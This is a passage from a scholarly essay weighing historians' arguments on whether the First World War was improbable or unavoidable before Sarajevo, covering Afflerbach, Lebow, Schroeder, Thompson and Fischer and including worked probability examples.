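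Lebow seems to have become less confident that Europe would have avoided war before 1917. In the reworked version of the 2000 article, he calls it possible but "extremely unlikely" that some other provocation would have met the conditions that Sarajevo met. By 2014 he was arguing, in words Meynell quotes, that had the archduke survived, a war in the next three years would have required "another acute crisis and equally irresponsible behaviour by the great powers". This claim is more modest, because Europe had been through three acute crises in the six years before 1914. It also makes the three years after 1914 the critical ones for Levy's objection that German leaders knew their time was running out.

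## The "improbable war" argument of Afflerbach, Stevenson and their contributors

Lebow asks what the war depended on, but says less about how likely a great war was before Princip fired. A group of historians met at Emory University in Atlanta in October 2004 to discuss that question, and *An Improbable War?* (Afflerbach and Stevenson, 2007) collects revised versions of their papers. Few of the eighteen contributors follow the July crisis day by day. Most write about what came before it: diplomacy, armaments, public opinion, religion and ideas of honour, and how European affairs looked from Constantinople, Tokyo and Washington.

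The editors asked whether the war followed from European politics as they stood in 1914 or broke with them. If it followed from them, the outlook of a whole generation explains it, but if it was a break, historians should look harder at the mistakes of a fairly small number of diplomats, politicians and generals. The question had become more pressing because research had undermined the old picture of Europeans going cheerfully to war. Weinrich (2013), in *»Grosser Krieg«, grosse Ursachen?*, a review essay on recent books about the war's causes, suggests that the improbable-war thesis was partly a response to that research. Once historians had shown that most people met the outbreak with surprise or shock, they had to either rethink the pre-war years too or dismiss contemporaries as naive.

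The title of the volume is a question, and the contributors disagree about the answer. Weinrich counts only two chapters, by Afflerbach himself and by Friedrich Kießling, that defend improbability in the narrow sense. A Western Front association's review, *An Improbable War*, reports more common ground on a weaker claim. Most contributors think the war was not inevitable, and all of them accept that the arms competition and the generals' narrow idea of security put peace in danger. The main chapters divide roughly like this:

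| View | Contributors |
|---|---|
| A great war was improbable, and confidence in peace helped to bring it about | Afflerbach, Kießling |
| War was improbable until 28 June 1914 and very hard to avoid afterwards | Williamson |
| Peace was in danger, but governments could have kept it | Schulz, Stevenson, Kronenbitter |
| A supposed cause did not make war unavoidable | Epkenhans (the naval race), Chickering (war enthusiasm) |
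| Shared attitudes made governments less willing to give way | Frevert (honour), Sanborn (Russian patriotism) |
| War was close to unavoidable | Schroeder, Röhl |

Most of the chapters stop short of calling the war improbable. A war can be avoidable and still likely.

### What Afflerbach thinks people expected

Afflerbach's chapter is called "The Topos of Improbable War in Europe before 1914". A topos is a commonplace, and the title responds to an earlier essay by Wolfgang Mommsen on the topos of inevitable war. Afflerbach begins by noting that many people remembered the years before 1914 as a golden age of security, which is hard to reconcile with Europe's repeated crises in that period.

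Such memories are poor evidence by themselves. Jones and Weinrich (2013), in *The Pre-1914 Period*, point out that the idea of a golden age took shape after war broke out, because it gave people a way to talk about their grief and shock. Afflerbach therefore needs evidence from before August 1914, and he looks for it among the people who would have had to decide to go to war.

One of Afflerbach's examples is the renewal of the Triple Alliance in December 1912. The second Moroccan crisis had set Germany against France and Britain the year before, and the First Balkan War was under way. Mommsen dates a "cult" of inevitability from around this time. If German, Austro-Hungarian and Italian leaders had expected a European war, they would probably have discussed it in talks about their military alliance. Afflerbach finds that they paid the idea little attention and thought such a war extremely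 unlikely. Some contemporaries took the peaceful end of the Moroccan crisis as a sign that the great powers had become more reluctant to fight one another.

This is better evidence than memoirs, but it comes from eighteen months before Sarajevo and from only one of the two blocs. Much happened in those months to make Austria-Hungary more anxious.

Afflerbach explains the confidence mainly by deterrence. The powers had huge armies and were tied to allies, so a war between any two of them threatened to draw in most of the others, and nobody seemed likely to risk that. Kurt Riezler, personal assistant to the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, likewise argued in a book he wrote in the autumn of 1913 that fear of the consequences had made a great war practically impossible. He thought the alliances helped to preserve peace because they made the results of a war so hard to calculate. From this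 he derived a policy of calculated risk. Brinkmanship looked fairly safe on his theory, because if every government dreaded war, one that pushed hard in a dispute could expect its opponent to give way.

Generals and socialists seem not to fit this picture. The generals kept asking for a preventive war, and in 1912 the retired general Friedrich von Bernhardi published *Germany and the Next War*. Afflerbach thinks the soldiers still considered a great war improbable, and Weinrich compares his reading of Bernhardi to hearing someone whistle in the dark. The socialists constantly warned that war was coming, but Afflerbach suspects they did so because the warning was one of their best arguments. They were as surprised as everyone else when war came. On 30 July 1914 the French socialist leader Jean Jaurès still thought the crisis would pass, as the one in 1911 had.

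Jaurès's remark is significant because he made it during the crisis and had every political reason to be alarmed. But if Afflerbach treats calm statements as evidence that people thought war unlikely and dismisses alarmed ones as rhetoric or bravado, hardly any statement could count against his argument.

He also argues more generally that if people had really thought war unavoidable, they would have expected the murders at Sarajevo to lead to it quickly, and they did not. This is evidence against the idea that Europeans were expecting war that summer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they expected a great war eventually, which is what Mombauer thinks the governments feared, because people can be sure that a war will come one day and still be surprised when it does.

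Jones and Weinrich also find that Europeans before 1914 usually spoke of a future war as possible rather than certain. French pupils could read in a schoolbook that "war is not probable, but it is possible". Yet Jones and Weinrich also describe widespread unease and fatalism, and think that optimism about progress went together with fear of losing it. People who shared this mood could have held quite different beliefs about how likely war was.

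### How confidence could cause a war

Afflerbach thinks that contemporaries considered a great war improbable, and that this belief helped to cause the war. Some statesmen were so sure of peace that they neglected ordinary precautions.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a government is deciding whether to press a demand. It gains G if its opponent yields and loses L if war follows. If p is the chance of war, the government gains on average by pressing the demand when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or when p is less than G/(G + L). If war would be nineteen times as bad as the diplomatic success would be good, the government should press on only if the chance of war is below 1 in 20. Leaders who put it at 1 in 50 will go ahead. If the true chance is 1 in 5, they have taken a terrible risk without wanting war or thinking it likely.

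The estimate of 1 in 50 might have been right a few years earlier, when governments were more careful. In that case, the leaders mistakenly treated the danger as fixed, though it depended partly on how cautiously they behaved. If leaders on both sides reason this way, each will wait for the other to back down. The review *An Improbable War* compares this complacency with that of the *Titanic*'s crew, who did not slow down when they were in danger.

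The belief that war was improbable made statesmen careless, and their carelessness would be dangerous whether or not the belief was true. This is a difficulty for Afflerbach, because the more careless the statesmen were, the more likely war actually was. He could reply that overconfidence matters only in a serious crisis, so the risk of war could be high in a crisis but low in an average year. If one year in ten brought a serious crisis, and three in ten such crises ended in war, the yearly risk would be 3 per cent. But Europe had three acute crises in the six years before 1914. At that rate, with the same three-in-ten chance of war per crisis, the yearly risk would be 15 per cent, and a great war within a decade would be more likely than not.

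It is also doubtful how careless the German leaders were. They did misjudge Russia. Weinrich stresses their belief that Russia was unready for war and would therefore abandon Serbia, which fits Afflerbach's account well. But he adds that civilian and military leaders alike knew all along that the crisis might escalate. They accepted the risk because they were gloomy about Germany's future. In the calculation above, confidence lowers p, the chance of war. Fear of a later war lowers L, because peace now might only mean fighting later on worse terms. Either could make the gamble look acceptable, and both seem to have influenced the leaders in Berlin.

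### Kießling on the wars that governments avoided

Kießling reaches a similar conclusion from the history of détente, the easing of tension between rival powers. He thinks historians have concentrated too much on what made relations worse and neglected the repeated and often successful attempts to improve them.

In his introduction to the volume, former American president Jimmy Carter blames excessively binding treaties for the war. Kießling takes nearly the opposite view of the alliances. He calls them an "unstable system of blocs", meaning that they were looser than they appear in hindsight and that members had to keep renewing them. A government could always seek better relations with a power in the other bloc. Britain and Germany did this between 1911 and 1913, which reduced the danger of war and helped the powers mediate during the Balkan Wars.

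Détente had two harmful effects, though. First, it unsettled allies. If Britain could be friendly with Germany, the Russians might wonder how far they could count on Britain, and an easing of tension might turn into a new alignment. Governments therefore worked hard to keep their allies, and in the summer of 1914 they gave their alliances a very high priority. Second, détente made German leaders overconfident. They had seen the powers avoid war several times and expected to avoid it again. Kießling calls this the "topos of repeatedly avoided war".

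The first effect makes governments nervous about losing an ally and the second makes them relaxed about the danger of war, and a government can feel both at once. In July 1914 that was a bad combination, because it encouraged leaders to back their allies firmly and to worry too little about where this might lead.

The leaders' inference from the earlier crises was also weak. Even if each of the three crises between 1908 and 1913 had carried a one in five chance of a great war, the chance of avoiding one in all three would have been 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

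Kießling's claim is more modest than Afflerbach's. Weinrich notes that Kießling treats détente as an ordinary way for governments to seek advantage as well as keep the peace. His evidence shows that relations between the blocs could and did improve, but not that they were improving overall by June 1914.

### Arms races, general staffs and crowds

Several contributors take a factor that historians have blamed for the war and ask how much it explains. Michael Epkenhans writes about the naval race between Britain and Germany. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, overcame all the resistance at home to his building programme, and the rivalry poisoned relations between the two countries. By 1914 the worst was over and Britain had won, not least because Tirpitz had run out of money. Epkenhans concludes that the race damaged Germany's international position but did not trigger the war.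 This helps Afflerbach a little, because one source of danger was shrinking. But the race does more to explain why Britain and Germany distrusted each other than why Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia.

The competition between armies was more dangerous. Stevenson finds that it destabilized relations between the powers and was a critical threat to peace. He also notes that earlier arms races had ended without war. Political leaders could have found peaceful ways to make their countries secure, and the race might have turned into a long armed stand-off, a "cold war". He is more cautious than his co-editor, because he shows that a peaceful outcome was possible without claiming that it was likely. The earlier races are also only limited evidence that this one could have ended peacefully, because the German general staff expected it to make their war plan useless by 1916 or 1917.

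The powers had little prospect of ending the arms competition by agreement. Jost Dülffer, who writes about the two Hague peace conferences, finds that every state insisted on its right to arm as it saw fit. But governments planned a third conference for 1915, and he thinks arms control and arbitration might then have gained some momentum.

According to Günther Kronenbitter, Moltke and Conrad, the German and Austro-Hungarian chiefs of staff, both expected a great war to devastate European civilization for decades, and neither thought its outcome predictable. They prepared for it anyway because they had a narrow idea of military security and of their personal duty. Neither man had the authority to start a war, and Kronenbitter does not think their planning made one unavoidable, but he describes it as a heavy burden on the peace.

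Kronenbitter's findings are hard to reconcile with the argument about deterrence. Afflerbach thinks statesmen felt safe because they believed a great war would be so terrible that nobody would risk it. Conrad knew how terrible it might be and wanted to fight anyway. At the height of the July crisis he wrote in a private letter, which Jones and Weinrich quote from another of Kronenbitter's works, "It will be a hopeless battle". He thought Austria-Hungary had to fight so that the old monarchy and its army would not go under without glory. More awareness of the danger would not have restrained him. Overconfidence explains the actions of the civilians in Berlin better than it explains Conrad's.

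Roger Chickering examines popular enthusiasm for war, using the medium-sized German city of Freiburg as a case study. He argues that the dramatic public scenes of the summer of 1914 had their own political and cultural causes, and do not prove that a deep-seated German love of war had made the conflict probable. This removes one argument that war was likely, but it is little help in estimating how likely war was, because the crowds gathered after the crisis had begun and so could not have caused it, and a few dozen people made the decisions.

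Other contributors describe attitudes that mattered more to those few dozen. Ute Frevert thinks ideas of manly honour made it much harder for governments to accept mediation or back down. Joshua Sanborn finds that Russian patriotism took several forms and that conservatives, including the tsar, distrusted it. But in July 1914, deep concern for Russia's standing as a great power hardened its policy. Russian leaders chose a war that none of them welcomed and many thought badly timed. If Frevert and Sanborn are right, leaders might have taken the same risks even with a correct estimate of the danger.

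### Conferences, and Vienna before Sarajevo

Matthias Schulz studies the Concert of Europe, the great powers' practice of settling disputes through meetings, from 1815 to 1914. He finds that the powers still had adequate ways of keeping the peace in 1914, and that a conference or a joint peacekeeping effort could have resolved the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. This supports the view that war was avoidable. But Schulz also thinks that war became more probable as the international system lost its ethical foundation, so he leans away from Afflerbach's view that it was improbable.

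Schulz also counts international crises and names the Habsburg monarchy as the leading source of instability in Europe, but Schroeder sees the monarchy as a victim of the system. The count is also relevant to the thesis, because Austria-Hungary could refuse a conference, and in July 1914 its leaders did not want one.

Samuel Williamson's chapter on Vienna makes the clearest case that war was improbable before 28 June 1914. He finds that the Habsburg leaders had not yet decided whether to fight Serbia and had other political priorities. Without the murders, he argues, they would not have chosen war. He also finds that the Austrians made their own decision and that German pressure was not decisive. In *As the Centenary Approaches*, a survey of research on the war, Jones reports that Williamson and Ernest May reached the same conclusion about German pressure in a literature review.

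But Williamson thinks the shots at Sarajevo made a previously improbable war largely unavoidable. Afflerbach believes that statesmen stumbled into war because they kept underestimating the danger during July. Williamson argues that the main decision, to fight Serbia, was deliberate and came soon after the murders. Both could be right if the Austrians intended a local war and were careless about the risk of a European one.

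### The odds and the trigger

Lebow and Afflerbach both oppose the view that the war was inevitable, but they make different claims, and either could be right without the other. Lebow argues that the war depended on a trigger, and he relies on what happened in Sarajevo and Vienna. Afflerbach argues that the war was improbable beforehand, so he needs evidence about Europe as a whole in the preceding years.

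The two arguments support each other in places. Lebow describes a Kaiser and a chancellor who thought that Russia would stay out and so did not feel that they were choosing between war and peace. Their belief is a good example of the misplaced confidence that Afflerbach has in mind. Williamson's findings support both arguments, since he thinks that war was unlikely before the murders and would not have happened without them.

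In other respects, Lebow's and Afflerbach's arguments conflict. Lebow wrote in 2014 that a later war would have needed another acute crisis and equally irresponsible behaviour by the powers. If Afflerbach and Kießling are right, the second condition would not have been hard to meet, because statesmen had learned over several years to be overconfident, and another peaceful summer would probably have made them more so. If Franz Ferdinand had lived, they might have been just as reckless in the next crisis. So the stronger Afflerbach's explanation of the July crisis is, the harder it is to believe that the war depended entirely on Princip.

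Lebow and Afflerbach also differ about Berlin. Lebow describes Bethmann Hollweg as a fatalist who expected a European war sooner or later and feared that Germany's chances were getting worse. Afflerbach thinks that German leaders, like other Europeans, doubted that such a war would come at all. The chancellor may have wavered between these views, or he may have expected a war eventually but doubted that this crisis would cause it. If he thought war was coming anyway, he is a poor example of the general confidence in peace that Afflerbach describes.

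### How historians received the argument

Afflerbach and Stevenson's volume had a good reception. The publisher's page quotes *German Studies Review*, which called it "a landmark book", and *The International History Review*, which saw its value in the individual chapters. Publishers choose which sentences to quote, so we can learn little from them about reviewers' objections.

Jones names Afflerbach and Stevenson's volume and William Mulligan's *The Origins of the First World War* (2010) as the two key books in the reassessment of whether the war was inevitable. In 2013 she judged that opinion strongly favoured the view that the war was avoidable, and that its outbreak had largely come as a surprise, which is a weaker position than Afflerbach's.

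Weinrich ranks the thesis among the most important and most discussed contributions of those years. He thinks it did a lot to free historians from reading everything before 1914 as a prelude to war, and that by 2013 this more open view seemed obvious, as it had not in 2007. Afflerbach attributes the outbreak to "individual failures" and "grave professional mistakes", but Weinrich asks how those failures relate to the culture of Europe, or of Germany in particular. If many of the people in charge made similar mistakes in the same month, something they had in common may explain it.

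Two of the best-known later accounts adopted part of the argument. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark argues that the assassination transformed the situation, and that if it had failed there would very probably have been no European war. He draws at least as much on the kind of case Lebow makes as on Afflerbach's. Mulligan is closer to Afflerbach. He writes that a general war was not "even a probable" outcome of the rivalries before 1914, and stresses that the great powers had kept the peace among themselves for longer than at almost any time since the mid-seventeenth century. He also sees signs that tension might have eased: Britain and Russia were falling out over Central Asia, Germany was working successfully with Britain and France in the Ottoman Empire, and the arms race was slowing.

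But Mulligan thinks the danger grew after 1911, especially from 1913. Austria-Hungary lost faith in the Concert during the Balkan Wars and began to act alone, sending Serbia an ultimatum in October 1913. Russia took a harder line after a dispute that winter over a German general's post in Constantinople. In May 1914 Bethmann Hollweg learned that Britain and Russia were discussing naval cooperation and became less confident that Britain would restrain its partners. By June, in Mulligan's account, the leaders of Austria-Hungary, Russia and Germany had decided to defend their interests more assertively, and the Sarajevo murders came when they were least disposed to preserve the peace.

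## The argument that a great war was likely or unavoidable

Lebow and Afflerbach both argued against a view that many historians had taken almost for granted. F. H. Hinsley, a British historian of international relations, wrote that if the Sarajevo crisis had not brought on a great war, some other crisis "would have precipitated a great war at no distant date". Lebow quotes this claim in order to reject it.

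Hinsley can agree with Lebow that Princip succeeded by a fluke and that the war of August 1914 would not have happened without him. Hinsley's claim is about some great war, not necessarily that one, so the fact that the archduke might have survived does not count against it. But he has to assume that serious crises would have kept coming and that one would soon have led to war.

Hinsley's "would have" is a strong claim. Suppose, for illustration, that Europe faced three more serious crises before 1920. If each had a one in four chance of ending in a great war, the chance of at least one such war was 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. A great war would then have been more likely than not, but Hinsley claims much more than that. For the chance to reach 90 per cent, each crisis would have needed about a 54 per cent chance of ending in war. Hinsley therefore needs a reason to think that crises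 had become extremely dangerous and would have stayed so for several more years.

The power transition theorists A. F. K. Organski, Jacek Kugler and Robert Gilpin explain the largest wars by changes in the balance of power between a leading state and a rising challenger. Before 1914 Britain was the leading state and Germany the challenger. In this theory Princip hardly matters, because German industry would have kept outgrowing British industry even if the archduke had lived.

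The theory helps to explain why Britain cared so much about the outcome of a war on the continent. But German leaders in July 1914 were worried mainly about the growth of Russia, and they hoped that Britain would stay out. Several transitions were also happening at once. Schroeder points out that the United States was outgrowing Germany about as fast as Germany was outgrowing Britain, and that Russian industry was growing fastest of all. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. Gilpin accepts that a declining power can respond in ways other than fighting, and Lebow replies that a theory which leaves room for choice cannot predict which choice a government will make.

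Political scientists who compare many wars reach a similar conclusion. Great powers that are close neighbours fight more often than other pairs of states, especially when their relative strength is changing. Several pairs of powers fitted that description in 1914. This is a reason to think the risk of war was above average, but it is not enough to predict whether war would break out that year.

### Thompson on rivalries

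William Thompson's *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003) replies directly to Lebow's 2000 article. The title refers to Bundy's remark about Pleikus and streetcars, which Lebow had disputed. Thompson thinks so many rivalries had become entangled in Europe by 1914 that people should have expected incidents that could trigger a war, and expected one of them to escalate.

A rivalry, in this sense, is a lasting relationship in which two governments see each other as threats and expect more trouble. Austria-Hungary had rivalries with Serbia and Russia, and Germany had rivalries with Russia, France and Britain. Incidents become more frequent as rivalries multiply. For example, if each of five rivalries has a 10 per cent chance of producing a serious incident in any year, independently of the others, there will be at least one incident in about 41 per cent of years (1 − 0.9⁵).

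The links between the rivalries matter even more than their number. If Serbia gained ground against Austria-Hungary, so did Russia, whose client Serbia was. Germany lost, because it relied on Austria-Hungary to tie down part of the Russian army, and France benefited from anything that weakened Germany. So four great powers had a stake in a quarrel over a small Balkan kingdom, and each had to consider what its own rival would gain if it did nothing. If the same rivalries had been separate, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed between those two countries.

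Thompson supports his argument with data on rivalries and disputes, which can show how many pairs of states were rivals at the same time and how often they threatened or used force. If many pairs were rivals and they clashed often, possible triggers for a war were common. For example, according to Schroeder, Austria-Hungary and Serbia had gone to the brink of war at least four times in the five years before the assassination, including three times in the last year. At that rate, another possible trigger would have come soon.

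But none of those four confrontations led to a great war. Lebow can say that they were the wrong kind of incident, because none of them changed minds in Vienna and Berlin as Sarajevo did. Counting disputes cannot refute this, because a count treats them all alike. Nor can it show whether frequent disputes without war were a sign of danger or a sign that governments had become good at managing them. For that we would need to know how often disputes turned into great-power wars in conditions like those of 1914, and there are too few such periods for a reliable estimate.

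Someone who shares Thompson's view can reply that the effects of disputes accumulate. Russian leaders gave way over Bosnia in 1909 and resolved never to do so again, so the peaceful end of one crisis made the next harder to settle. This is probably the best argument for treating a run of disputes as a warning, but it relies on evidence of the leaders' thinking rather than on the number of disputes.

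### Were Lebow's three chains independent?

Lebow's model requires three conditions to hold at once, one each in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg. How surprising it was that they coincided depends on how they were related. In his original article, as quoted by Thompson, Lebow called the chains of causes behind them "interdependent". In the reworked chapter, he twice calls them "largely independent", but also writes that the important variables were not independent, because the effect of each depended on the others.

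He may mean that the chains had separate origins but affected one another once they met. That would be consistent, but it leaves open whether the three conditions tended to occur in the same years. To see how much this matters, suppose each condition is present in 30 per cent of years.

| How the conditions are related | Share of years with all three |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 2.7 per cent, or about one year in 37 |
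| Linked by a shared cause, as in the example below | About 18 per cent, or between one year in five and one in six |
| Always present together | 30 per cent, or about three years in ten |

If the three conditions are independent, the chance that all of them occur in a given year is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If they always occur together, it is 30 per cent.

For the middle row, suppose that one year in four is a bad year across Europe. Each condition has a 90 per cent chance of being present in a bad year and a 10 per cent chance in any other year. Each is still present in 30 per cent of years overall, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the chance of all three being present together is 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³, or about 18 per cent. The shared cause makes the coincidence nearly seven times as common, although no single condition is more frequent.

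Some of Lebow's starting points do look separate. The Ottoman collapse in the Balkans, for example, did not cause Russia's industrial growth. By 1912, however, events in one chain were driving the others. The Balkan Wars weakened Austria-Hungary, which alarmed Germany, and Schroeder calls the two allies' problems "Siamese twins". Russia's arms programme both threatened the German war plan and left the Austro-Hungarian army further behind.

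In Schroeder's account, Italy learned from the 1890s onwards that it could play the two alliances off against each other, and this success emboldened it to attack Tripoli in 1911. If so, the attack that set off the Balkan Wars, which Lebow treats as a stray accident, grew out of the same competition between the powers that was making Germany insecure.

The links between the conditions did not always make war more likely. During the Balkan Wars some Austro-Hungarian leaders wanted to fight, and Germany held them back, partly to preserve the peace and partly to serve its own aims. If Germany tended to become more careful whenever Austria-Hungary became more reckless, the conditions would have coincided in fewer than 2.7 per cent of years. By the summer of 1914 Germany was no longer restraining Austria-Hungary. Schroeder thinks the German government had in effect decided earlier that year to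 stand by its ally.

So Thompson is right that we cannot treat the three conditions as independent. Lebow does not put numbers on his model, but multiplying three small probabilities would make the war look much less likely than it was. Whether this damages his main argument depends on what the conditions' shared cause was. If it was a lasting pressure, such as the arms race or the decline of Austria-Hungary, then by 1914 the risk of war was high every year. If it was the murder itself, which Lebow says caused the final changes of mind in Vienna and Berlin, then years of high risk were as rare as such assassinations. It seems most likely that the lasting pressures had brought all three governments close to risking war, and that the murder led two of them to risk it.

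### What would have kept the peace

Paul Schroeder, whose chapter appears with Levy's and Lebow's in the volume on necessary conditions, goes further than Thompson and argues that the war had become unavoidable by 1914. He asks what would have kept the peace and whether any government was likely to do it, instead of asking, as historians usually do, what caused the war.

Schroeder accepts most of the usual account of July 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary gambled on a local war and knowingly risked a general one, and without their gamble no war would have broken out at that time. But historians who conclude from this that the war was avoidable assume that the two governments had another reasonable way to protect themselves. Schroeder calls such assumptions "embedded counterfactuals". He complains that historians rarely test them, and he examines the main ones.

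Schroeder doubts that Germany could have made itself safe by behaving better. He thinks that France and Russia feared Germany mainly because of its position and strength, so if Germany had shown restraint, they would have concluded that their alliance was working and kept it. He cites research on South Africa which found that German policy there regularly made Britain hostile, whatever Germany intended.

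Another argument is that Germany needed only to wait, because its economy would soon dominate Europe. But the more Germany traded, the more it had to lose from a naval blockade, which British leaders planned to impose if war came. Schroeder doubts that any government in 1914 would have trusted its safety to open markets while its rivals were overtaking it on land and already outmatched it at sea.

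Historians often say that Austria-Hungary should have reformed internally. Schroeder replies that the monarchy had reformed a good deal since 1867, and that this had weakened its foreign policy. As its peoples gained more freedom to pursue their own claims, it became harder to get them to agree on taxes for the army. Reform would not have satisfied the neighbours either, because Serbian, Romanian and Italian nationalists wanted Austro-Hungarian territory, however well the people living there were treated.

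These remedies also worked against each other. When Germany restrained Austria-Hungary between 1910 and 1913, it helped prevent a general war and improved its relations with Russia and Britain, but added to the despair in Vienna. If Austria-Hungary had grown stronger, the Entente powers would have seen a stronger Germany, because they regarded the two as one enemy.

Schroeder considers the view that a collision was certain too deterministic, although his argument may seem to imply it. He argues that no great power was ready to start a general war over most of Europe's quarrels, including those over Alsace-Lorraine, colonies and the naval race. Only three powers were prepared to start one at all, and for limited reasons. Russia would fight to keep others from controlling the Turkish Straits, or to avoid another humiliation like that of 1909. Germany would fight to prevent its army from becoming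 decisively inferior, whether through Russian rearmament or the loss of its ally. Austria-Hungary would fight to stop the decline of its position in the Balkans.

These problems were old, and the three empires had a good record of dealing with them. Russia, Austria and Prussia had repeatedly come close to war and then backed away. Austria and Russia were rivals in the Balkans for generations, yet between 1740 and 1914 they fought each other only in 1809 and 1812, when Napoleon forced them into campaigns that neither wanted.

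Schroeder compares the powers to five trains racing to a station. All five run so close together that an accident to one would involve the rest, but only three are on a possible collision course. The drivers of those three have been over the line before and know when to slow down and which sidings to use. This time none of the drivers does what is needed, because they all believe that giving way means losing the race and that preventing a crash is somebody else's job.

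In 1914, slowing down would have meant collective action by the great powers. They could have asked Austria-Hungary to hand over its complaint against Serbia, investigated the murders themselves and forced Serbia to accept the results. They had done similar things in the nineteenth century, when they made Greece and other Balkan states stop their campaigns against the Ottoman Empire and kept the Ottomans from taking revenge. To calm the Germans, Britain and France could have promised not to support a Russian attack. Bismarck had made Russia a similar promise in 1887, that Germany would not join an Austrian and British offensive.

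Nobody tried anything like this. For almost a month after the murders, the Entente powers carried on with other business, although everyone knew that Austria-Hungary and Serbia were mortal enemies and that Russia backed Serbia. Schroeder attributes this inaction to beliefs that all the governments shared. War had become unavoidable, he writes, "because the actions needed to avoid it had become unthinkable". A British or French minister who gave up some advantage to shore up Austria-Hungary would have looked like a fool abroad and ruined himself at home.

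This helps explain why nobody outside Vienna and Berlin stepped in early, a question Lebow mostly passes over. But a simpler explanation for at least part of the delay is that other governments had little but rumours to go on until 23 July. A minister may fail to call a conference because the idea is unthinkable to him, or because he does not yet know how bad things are.

The claim that collective action had become unthinkable also goes too far. Grey repeatedly proposed a conference once he understood the danger. The powers had managed the Balkan Wars through meetings in London, and early in 1914 they settled the dispute over the German general in Constantinople, which Schroeder himself cites as a case of the old diplomacy still working. He could answer that Grey acted late, and that a conference to mediate fell far short of what was needed, since someone also had to make Serbia comply. That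 reply is fair, but it shows only that collective action was unlikely to succeed, while his argument requires it to have been out of the question.

Schroeder rules out many changes as implausible because they would have required leaders to think in ways that were foreign to them, but Franz Ferdinand's survival would not have required anyone to think differently. Schroeder answers that different events in July would have changed only the "occasion, timing, and form of the final collision". So he too is arguing that some great war had to come, but he does not say by when. He even allows that the competition could conceivably have continued for some time without one. In that time, leaders would have died or lost office, and their successors might have had other ideas about sensible foreign policy.

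Schroeder asks other historians to defend the counterfactuals hidden in their accounts. The same standard applies to his own claims that another occasion for war would have arisen and that the powers would have been just as passive when it did. He acknowledges that he is illustrating a kind of inevitability that might be impossible to demonstrate. But he does establish that peace needed more than the absence of bad luck, because somebody had to deal with the decline of Austria-Hungary and no government was preparing to do so in 1914.

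### War by decision

Fritz Fischer and John Röhl also reject the idea of an accidental war, in their case because they think German leaders wanted a war, or at least were ready to choose one. Fischer, a historian at Hamburg, caused a long and bitter dispute in West Germany in the 1960s with this argument. Röhl, a biographer of Wilhelm II, put more weight on the Kaiser and the military men around him.

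Part of Fischer's evidence is a programme of sweeping territorial and economic demands that the German government drew up in September 1914, when a quick victory still seemed possible. Fischer saw it as a continuation of a drive for world power that had shaped German policy before the war. Schroeder says in a footnote that Fischer may go too far in treating the wartime aims as the motives for earlier policy, but he thinks they do reflect what the German elite already had in mind. The programme is still weak evidence about the decisions of July, because a government that expects to win will soon think of things to demand, whatever its reasons for fighting.

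According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the writers who blame Germany most strongly hold that its leaders decided on war at a meeting on 8 December 1912, which historians call the War Council. Wilhelm had just learned that Britain would not stand by while Germany crushed France, and he summoned his senior generals and admirals. Moltke wanted war, and the sooner the better. Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half so that the navy could prepare, and war came less than twenty months after the meeting.

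But the chancellor was not at the meeting, and one of the admirals present noted in his diary that it had produced almost nothing. The following year, Germany still helped to restrain Austria-Hungary. The War Council is good evidence that Moltke wanted a war and that Wilhelm was willing to listen to him, but much weaker evidence that the government had decided on one, let alone set a date. A plan for war in the summer of 1914 would also have needed a pretext, and the Germans did not arrange the assassination that provided it.

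Other historians blame Germany without supposing that it planned a great war. Lecture notes from MIT divide the claim that Germany caused the war into three main versions, two of which treat the war as inadvertent and one as deliberate. In July 1914, German leaders might have wanted Austria-Hungary to destroy Serbia without other powers intervening, and accepted some risk of a wider war. This is close to Lebow's account of a chancellor who hoped for a diplomatic triumph. Or they might have preferred a continental war against France and Russia, with Britain neutral, and only in that case was the war deliberate. Hardly anyone thinks they wanted the world war that they got.

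Fischer and Röhl agree with Schroeder that the war was no accident, but they differ with him on what would have prevented it. If German leaders chose war, as Fischer and Röhl argue, different leaders might have chosen peace. The war then depended largely on who held a few posts in Berlin, even if it was very likely once those men had made up their minds. If Schroeder is right, other men in the same posts would have faced the same threats with the same beliefs, and would probably have taken much the same risks.

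We cannot simply add Fischer and Röhl's argument to Schroeder's to get a stronger case for inevitability, because evidence that German leaders had good alternatives and turned them down supports the first but counts against the second. A weaker combination is plausible, in which Germany's position would have made an early war tempting to any government, and its leaders in 1914 were unusually ready to give in to that temptation. This would make a great war likely, but other leaders might have resisted.

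The two arguments also imply different roles for the assassination at Sarajevo. If Berlin had already decided on war, the assassination was only a pretext, and the archduke's survival would have postponed the war until German leaders found another, as Levy also expects. The pretext had to make Austria-Hungary willing to fight, since it had little reason to join a war over Morocco or Alsace. It also had to make Russia look like the aggressor, because Bethmann Hollweg would not go to war without the Social Democrats' support. German leaders could put pressure on Vienna and exaggerate the Russian threat, but they could not create both conditions whenever they liked.

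## Would another crisis have started the war?

Lebow thinks that if Princip had missed and the summer of 1914 had passed quietly, Germany would have remained tempted to go to war for about three more years, after which the temptation would have faded. Hinsley and Thompson think another crisis would have set off a great war before long, and Levy thinks German leaders would have made sure of it. They disagree about how often Europe produced incidents that could start a great war, and about how much longer such an incident would have led to one.

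When two things were both necessary for an outcome, people usually give more weight to the rarer one. Goertz and Levy illustrate this with a smoker who lights up in a house with a gas leak and causes an explosion. He has lit thousands of matches before, so we blame the leak. On an oil rig, where gas is often in the air, we blame the worker who lit the cigarette. The assassination resembles the match in the house if Europe constantly had crises like that of July 1914, and the cigarette on the rig if such crises were rare. Lebow argues that they were rare. He claims that hardly any other incident would have started the war, and that the period in which one could have done so lasted only a couple of years, whereas many other writers would have it run from about 1912 to 1918.

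### Were there other Sarajevos?

McGeorge Bundy remarked that incidents like Pleiku are streetcars, because another one will soon come along. That was a fair description of Vietnam, where the Vietcong were fighting a war and were almost certain to attack Americans again. Bundy also had only one president to persuade, and almost any attack that killed Americans would have helped him. In June 1914, by contrast, Austria-Hungary and Serbia were at peace, and an incident between them could start a great war only if several governments reacted to it in particular ways.

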